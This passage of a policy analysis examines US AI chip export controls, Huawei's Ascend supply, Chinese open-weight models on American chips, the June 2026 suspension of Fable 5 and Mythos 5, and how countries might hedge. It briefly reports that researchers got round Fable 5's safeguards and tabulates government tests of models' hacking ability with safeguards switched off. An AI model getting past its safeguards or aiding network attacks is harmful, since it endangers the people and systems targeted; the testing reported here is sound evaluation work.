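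Huawei's 950DT compares better with the B300 when price is taken into account. The B300 offers about 3.4 times as much computing speed per dollar, but the two chips offer equal memory bandwidth per dollar. Bandwidth often matters more than speed when a model generates an answer, because the chip has to read the model's weights from memory repeatedly. A ministry that only wants to run a finished model could get reasonable value from the 950DT, if it were able to buy any.

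That would be difficult, because the 950DT needs high-bandwidth memory and Chinese factories make little of it. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, of which about 320,000 will be 950DTs. Another 750,000 will be 950PRs, a version with slower memory that suits reading a user's prompt better than writing the reply. The remaining 430,000 will be older 910Cs, which depend on stockpiled and smuggled foreign memory. If Huawei could use only Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory, its output might stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

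Huawei has also acknowledged limits on China's chip supply. In a 2025 speech published by the company, it said that mainland China would lag in chip manufacturing for a relatively long time. *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026) reports that at its annual conference in September 2026, Huawei brought forward the training version of its next chip, the Ascend 960, by three quarters but admitted that supply could not keep up with demand. Huawei's rotating chairman, Eric Xu, told reporters there that few 950PRs were available and that the large 950DT systems were still in testing, according to a transcript on the Chinese news site ifeng.

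Prices have risen too. The Chinese business site Huxiu cites a Reuters report that the price of the 950PR rose from about 60,000 yuan (roughly $8,500) at the start of the year to more than 80,000 yuan (roughly $11,300). Quotes for the 950DT rose by 20% to 50% in two months.

Huawei does not publish overseas sales of Ascend chips, but they appear to be very small. AI Frontiers' *Exporting Advanced Chips Is Good for Nvidia, Not the US* reported in December 2025 that Huawei was not exporting them at all. In June 2026 the head of Huawei's cloud business in Latin America said only that the company was considering using them there (Patrick 2026, *Huawei considering deploying Ascend AI chips in Latin America, cloud chief says*). In September Xu said that Chinese customers came first and that only small quantities would go abroad. He expects the world's supply of AI chips to catch up with demand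 in about 2029, and China's perhaps later, according to another Huxiu report, from October 2026.

If Huawei exported 5% of its 2026 output, the rest of the world would get about 44,000 H100-equivalents. That is about 0.2% of Nvidia's output.

Still, Huawei could easily supply one important customer. Malaysia has been considering the 910C for a RM2 billion ($494 million) government AI project meant to keep national data under domestic control. *Malaysia weighs Huawei Ascend 910C for MYR2 billion sovereign AI cloud* (Wang, 2026) reports that the country had not announced a supplier by 8 September. Telecompaper's *Malaysia considers using Huawei chips for USD 494 million national AI project* therefore overstates the decision when it cites Bloomberg in calling this the first known case of a foreign government opting for Chinese AI chips. If Malaysia spent half the budget on chips at $20,000 each,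 it would need about 12,350, or 0.8% of Huawei's yearly production. Huawei might well find that many for such a prominent project.

However, the 910C would be an awkward chip to build a national system on. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei will use up its stock of foreign memory in 2026, so Malaysia might have to expand later with a different chip.

### Whether controls push buyers to Huawei

Nvidia argues that US restrictions help its competitors. According to Huxiu, it told investors in an August 2026 quarterly report that its difficulty in selling to Chinese data centres was helping rivals win customers and software developers. David Sacks made a broader version of the argument in 2025, warning that China was exporting Huawei chips and DeepSeek models to the "Global South" and that the United States would lose large parts of the world unless its own system was just as easy to buy.

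Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, says buyers who can't get US chips will mostly get none. AI Frontiers took the same view of Sacks's warning and pointed out that Huawei couldn't even meet demand in China.

Nvidia has a good case about the Chinese market. Xu said that, by Huawei's own count, Ascend has overtaken Nvidia there, although he gave no figures. Deng (2026), in *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China’s AI chip market*, also described Nvidia as retreating. But US controls only partly explain this retreat, because the Chinese government has also discouraged purchases of Nvidia chips.

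In other countries, the figures for 2026 support McGuire. A company in Bangkok that can't get a US licence can't simply order the same computing power from Huawei. It will probably wait, rent from an American cloud company or scale back its plans.

Malaysia's interest in the 910C came too early to be a reaction to the licence requirement, so it is weaker evidence for Sacks than it appears. *Malaysia weighs Huawei AI chips despite a US warning* (Stan, 2026) reported the interest on 8 September, more than two months before Malaysia went on the list. The new requirement could still strengthen Huawei's position, because a Malaysian government project would now need US permission for Nvidia chips as well.

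McGuire's "no AI chips" is also less serious than it sounds for a country with modest needs. Woodward and Rogoyski cite an estimate that better algorithms halve the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, a task that needs 800 chips today would need 100 of the same chips in two years. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) lists such adaptation as one reason chips are not a permanent chokepoint.

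Nvidia's point about developers is the one most likely to matter later. As more engineers in China learn to program Huawei's Ascend chips, the chips become easier to sell abroad once Huawei has enough to export. Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to trail Nvidia's by three to four years until at least 2030, so US companies would lose few foreign sales to Huawei before then. The controls could therefore succeed for several years and still leave Nvidia with a stronger rival in the 2030s. The US government has to decide whether those years of success are worth that risk, and it can't do so from current sales figures.

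### Chips from both countries

A data centre can hold both US and Chinese chips. Its operator could put Nvidia H200s in one hall and Huawei Ascend 950s in another, then send each job to whichever suits it. Training a single model across both would be impractical because each company's chips need their own software and network. Nvidia connects its chips with NVLink and InfiniBand, while Huawei has developed a system called UnifiedBus.

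The legal problem is harder to avoid. A company that uses Ascend chips risks breaching General Prohibition 10, and American suppliers may refuse to service its site. Putting the Ascend chips in a separate building doesn't help much, because the same company is still using them.

Putting the Ascend servers in a separate company helps more. State-linked Telekom Malaysia is managing the national AI project. If it ran the servers, a competitor in Johor with Nvidia chips would not be dealing in Huawei's products and would have no obvious reason to fear General Prohibition 10. Telekom Malaysia would carry the risk, and it presumably buys plenty of American software and network equipment.

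A country can have both US and Chinese AI chips more easily than a company can. How well this would work is uncertain, because no third country is known to run large numbers of Ascend chips alongside a large industry built on Nvidia chips. BIS could respond by treating every Malaysian licence application with more suspicion, although it has not said it would.

### Chinese models on American chips

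Models are much easier to mix. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own computers without the developer's help. AI Frontiers reports that Alibaba's Qwen overtook Meta's Llama as the most popular open model family in September 2025, and that many Western companies run Chinese open models on American chips. Chinese developers mix the systems too. Of 103 Chinese models released in 2024, they trained 100 on US hardware.

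Nvidia's chips run Chinese models such as Qwen as readily as American ones, which is a problem for US officials who hope that selling chips will also sell American models. 5G phone networks are different, because a country that buys Huawei's equipment has to use Huawei's software. Dean Ball, the main author of the 2025 order on exporting the American system, has acknowledged that the United States could help pay for data centres abroad that end up running Chinese models.

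The hardware for a good open model is fairly modest. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights. If the user stores each weight in 4 bits, the model takes up 1,400 gigabytes:

2.8 trillion weights × 4 bits ÷ 8 bits per byte = 1.4 trillion bytes

An H200 has 141 gigabytes of memory, so two eight-chip servers would have more than enough to hold the model. A ministry in Jakarta would need a US licence to import the servers, but nobody's permission to keep running the model afterwards. Serving a whole country would take many more servers.

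British and American government testers compared K3 with closed American models in July 2026. Their tests covered only hacking skills, as Woodward and Rogoyski explain:

| Test | Kimi K3 | Leading closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks in which the model took full control of the target program, out of 41 | 0 | 20 on average |
| Average progress through a simulated 32-step attack on a company network | Step 17 | Step 28.5 |
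| Complete attacks in ten attempts | 1 | 6 or 7 |

The testers had switched off the closed models' safeguards, so ordinary customers would not get these results. The gap was still large for a government that wants AI to find weaknesses in its own networks, but it probably matters less for translating documents or answering tax questions.

Both governments could make this combination harder. In July 2026, reports that the United States might restrict access to Chinese open-weight models brought protests from American start-ups and from companies including Microsoft and Nvidia. OpenAI and Anthropic were urging the government to restrict access. China could also stop its companies from releasing future models.

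Neither step would disable a copy that somebody has already downloaded. Woodward and Rogoyski therefore advise governments to keep lawful copies of the weights and enough hardware to run them. This is cheap and sensible, but the copy will fall behind newer models, and a US ban might stop American cloud companies from hosting it.

### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Most leading American models are closed. Customers reach them over the internet, and the developer can cut off their access at any time. In June 2026, the US government showed that it could force a developer to do so.

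Anthropic, an American AI company, described the events in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) and in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026):

- On 9 June it released two versions of a new model. Fable 5 was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of partners for defensive work on computer security.
- On 12 June, at 5:21 p.m. in Washington, it received an order to stop all foreign nationals from using either one. The order covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees.
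- The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everybody. Its other models stayed available.
- On 26 June the government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again.
- On 30 June it lifted the controls, and access returned on 1 July.

Woodward and Rogoyski describe the order as an "is informed" letter that imposed a licence requirement. Consistent with this, the commerce secretary wrote in a letter of 30 June that a licence was "no longer required" for exports, reexports or in-country transfers of the models (Cyber Security News, 2026). Anthropic called the order a directive to suspend access, which was its effect because the company had no licence.

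The government acted after Amazon researchers found a way round some of Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic says that older models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could find the same software flaws. If so, the order took away an American model while a Chinese model that could find the same flaws stayed available. But the original letter is not public, and Tech Policy Press notes that people involved disagree about what prompted it. One report, based on a single source, said officials worried that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos.

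Graylin and Rosenwasser write that this was the first time the United States had applied export controls to an AI model rather than chips. It was also hard to reconcile with BIS's long-standing view that using software over the internet was generally not an export.

The episode weakens the case for committing fully to the American system. British and Japanese users lost access along with everyone else, so being a US ally did not protect them. LBC reported that Anthropic asked Amazon to cut off users in every region, so using a different cloud company did not help either. The French president said that European governments could not build on models that might be switched off overnight.

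The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* argues that such risks may lead countries to choose Chinese AI. CEPA makes a similar argument and adds that no country can suddenly ban an open model. Neither gives figures for customers who switched. The suspension lasted 18 days and affected two models, and most users could move to one of Anthropic's older models. An interruption like that would inconvenience a company in Manila but give it little reason to rebuild everything on Chinese technology.

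A later order could be worse for foreign customers than the one in June. American customers lost access then too, which gave the government a strong reason to settle the matter quickly. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises companies to consider whether they need controls based on users' nationality. Once developers have such controls, the government could cut off foreigners alone and would face less pressure at home to restore their access. Governments may also limit access from the start. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reports that OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of approved customers.

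### The cost of switching

How much a country would lose by changing systems depends mainly on what its companies do with AI. Most developers write their programs with PyTorch, a free software library. PyTorch passes the work to "kernels", small programs that carry out operations such as matrix multiplication on the chip. Nvidia's kernels run on CUDA, and Huawei's run on an equivalent called CANN.

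If a program uses only common operations, Huawei probably already has kernels for them, and the developer changes little. If the developer wrote special kernels to get more speed out of Nvidia's chips, somebody has to write new ones for Ascend. Engineers then have to check that the model gives the same results, change how the chips exchange data, and look for the parts that have become slow. These are rough judgements of the effort:

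| What the user does | What has to change | Likely effort |
|---|---|---|
| Uses a model over the internet | The account, some code and the prompts | Days |
| Runs a popular open-weight model | The chips and the software that serves the model | Weeks |
| Adapts an open model with its own data | The same, plus the training programs | Weeks to months |
| Trains a large model from scratch | Special kernels, networking and fault handling | Months, with some risk of failure |

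No company seems to have published a full account, in money or working hours, of moving a complete system from CUDA to CANN. A few cases give an idea:

Huawei said its research teams worked from January to the end of April 2025 so that its 910B and 910C chips could keep up with demand for DeepSeek's models. Some of that work probably went into handling more users, but four months is a long time for a chipmaker to spend supporting one developer's models on its own chips.

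Huawei's researchers reported in a 2025 paper that training their Pangu Ultra MoE model at first used 18.9% of the Ascend chips' theoretical speed. Tuning raised this to 30%, so each chip did about 1.6 times as much work. A buyer without Huawei's engineers might stay closer to 18.9%.

The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had failed to complete a training run on Ascend chips, even with Huawei engineers on site. The company returned to Nvidia chips for training and used Ascend chips to run the finished model.

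All three cases date from 2025, and the software has improved since. Huawei opened CANN's source code to outside developers in August 2025, according to Caixin Global (2025). DeepSeek later released software that lets programmers use the same Python commands on both companies' chips, so they have less code to rewrite. Liao Heng, a chief scientist at Huawei's chip division, said in September 2026 that new programming languages were closing the gap with CUDA and that leading laboratories cared less about CUDA than they had two years earlier.

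Liao has an obvious interest in saying so, and Epoch AI still considers CANN far less mature. Both could be right, because a laboratory with fifty specialists can write its own kernels, while a bank in Kuala Lumpur needs software that already works.

For a large operator, programming may not be the biggest expense. Twenty engineers paid $80,000 a year would cost $800,000 if the move took them six months. A thousand new 950DTs would cost about $20 million at Epoch AI's assumed price. Taking 1,000 H200s out of service for three months would add up to $5.4 million in lost rent. Selling the old chips might recover some of this, if the operator can get any licence it needs.

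A country doesn't pay the full cost of switching at once, however, and leaving Nvidia is much cheaper when its chips are due for replacement than in the middle of their life. AI chips go out of date within a few years, and an operator chooses a supplier again each time it replaces them. The building, the power connection and much of the cooling can serve either US or Chinese chips.

A company that switches systems could find trust harder to recover than money. If it installs Ascend servers and later wants H200s, BIS may ask awkward questions about the servers. If it moves the other way, it would have to explain to Chinese partners why it was dropping Huawei, and citing US rules as the reason would be unwise under Chinese law.

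### Hedging and shared systems

A country hedges when it keeps a second option in case a supplier or government cuts it off. Since chips are scarce and models are easy to copy, the simplest hedge is to buy American chips, run open-weight models on some of them, and use closed American models where they do better. The country can then fall back on the open models if the US government suspends access to a closed one. If the Chinese government stops new open-weight releases, the country keeps the weights it already has and can still buy access to American models.

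The weak point is the hardware, because the chips a country already owns will keep working, but it can't expand or replace them without US permission. A small Ascend cluster in a separate company would reduce that risk but cause some trouble with BIS, and for most countries it would be too small to be worth it.

Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that a government would need tens of millions to the low hundreds of millions of dollars to build its own capacity to run models for sensitive work. Adapting an open model to a national language would cost a few million more. They think nearly every state outside the United States and China should give up on training models that match the leading ones. Such training usually takes a cluster of 100,000 chips, which costs $3 billion to $5 billion and needs replacing within years.

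AI has been compared with satellite navigation. The United States kept the ability to deny its GPS signal to others, so Europe, though an ally, built Galileo. The comparison explains why governments want alternatives, but it makes building one look too easy. Galileo needed to be about as good as GPS, which changed slowly, whereas the cost of training a leading AI model has grown by a factor of about 3.5 a year since 2020.

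Some people therefore propose a "third way", in which several countries share a mid-level system that none could justify alone. Woodward and Rogoyski's strategy includes pooling capability within a region. The European Union's plan for four or five AI "gigafactories", each with about 100,000 chips, is the largest effort of this kind.

Five Southeast Asian governments could easily afford to train a mid-level model together. At $2.50 per chip-hour, training DeepSeek's V3 would cost about $7 million, and staff, data and failed experiments would cost more than that. The governments would control the model, and it would handle Malay, Thai and Indonesian well. They could get much of the same benefit by adapting a free Chinese model, so the main reason to train their own would be to insure against losing access to new Chinese models.

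Countries that share data centres still depend on the chip suppliers. The European gigafactories will use imported chips. A shared data centre in Singapore would need US licences, and if one member gave a Chinese company too much computing power there, all the members could lose their next shipment. The members would also have to agree on who gets the chips when demand is high.

Countries might bargain better as a group than alone, though. Fulcrum recommends that Southeast Asian governments coordinate their export controls so that outside powers can't play them off against each other. Four of the five countries on the BIS list are in the region, and they could offer common checks on buyers in return for faster licences. But they also compete for the same data centres, so each has a reason to make its own deal first.

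### Where the argument holds

The case for having to choose is strong for chips and weak for almost everything else:

| Layer | Does a country have to choose? |
|---|---|
| Large numbers of AI chips | In practice yes, because only US-aligned suppliers can deliver them |
| Chip software | It follows the chips, though switching is getting easier |
| Buildings, power and cooling | No, except for companies that have promised to avoid Chinese equipment |
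| Data-centre customers | Operators may have to choose between large Chinese tenants and new US chips |
| Open-weight models | No |
| Closed models | No, but the government of the developer's country can cut off access |

Malaysia and Thailand come closest to having to choose, because Chinese companies use so much of their data-centre capacity. They mostly risk losing tenants, and can keep using Chinese models and ordinary Chinese equipment. Singapore faces a milder version of this choice and has stronger export controls to offer in return for easier access. Waiting for licences is likely to be a bigger problem for Indonesia and Brazil than any demand to drop Chinese suppliers.

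The UAE has tied its leading AI companies, but not the whole country, to the United States. Germany and Japan can buy American chips freely and have less reason to want Huawei's. Their main risk is a repeat of June 2026, and they have the resources to keep open models ready.

A country with no large data centres, such as Laos, is freest to use both systems. Its companies can switch between renting computing power from Amazon and from Alibaba, and they may never own a chip that either government wants to control. Russia and Iran cannot choose in this way, because the United States bars them from buying its AI chips. They can buy from China, but they will have to wait behind Huawei's Chinese customers.
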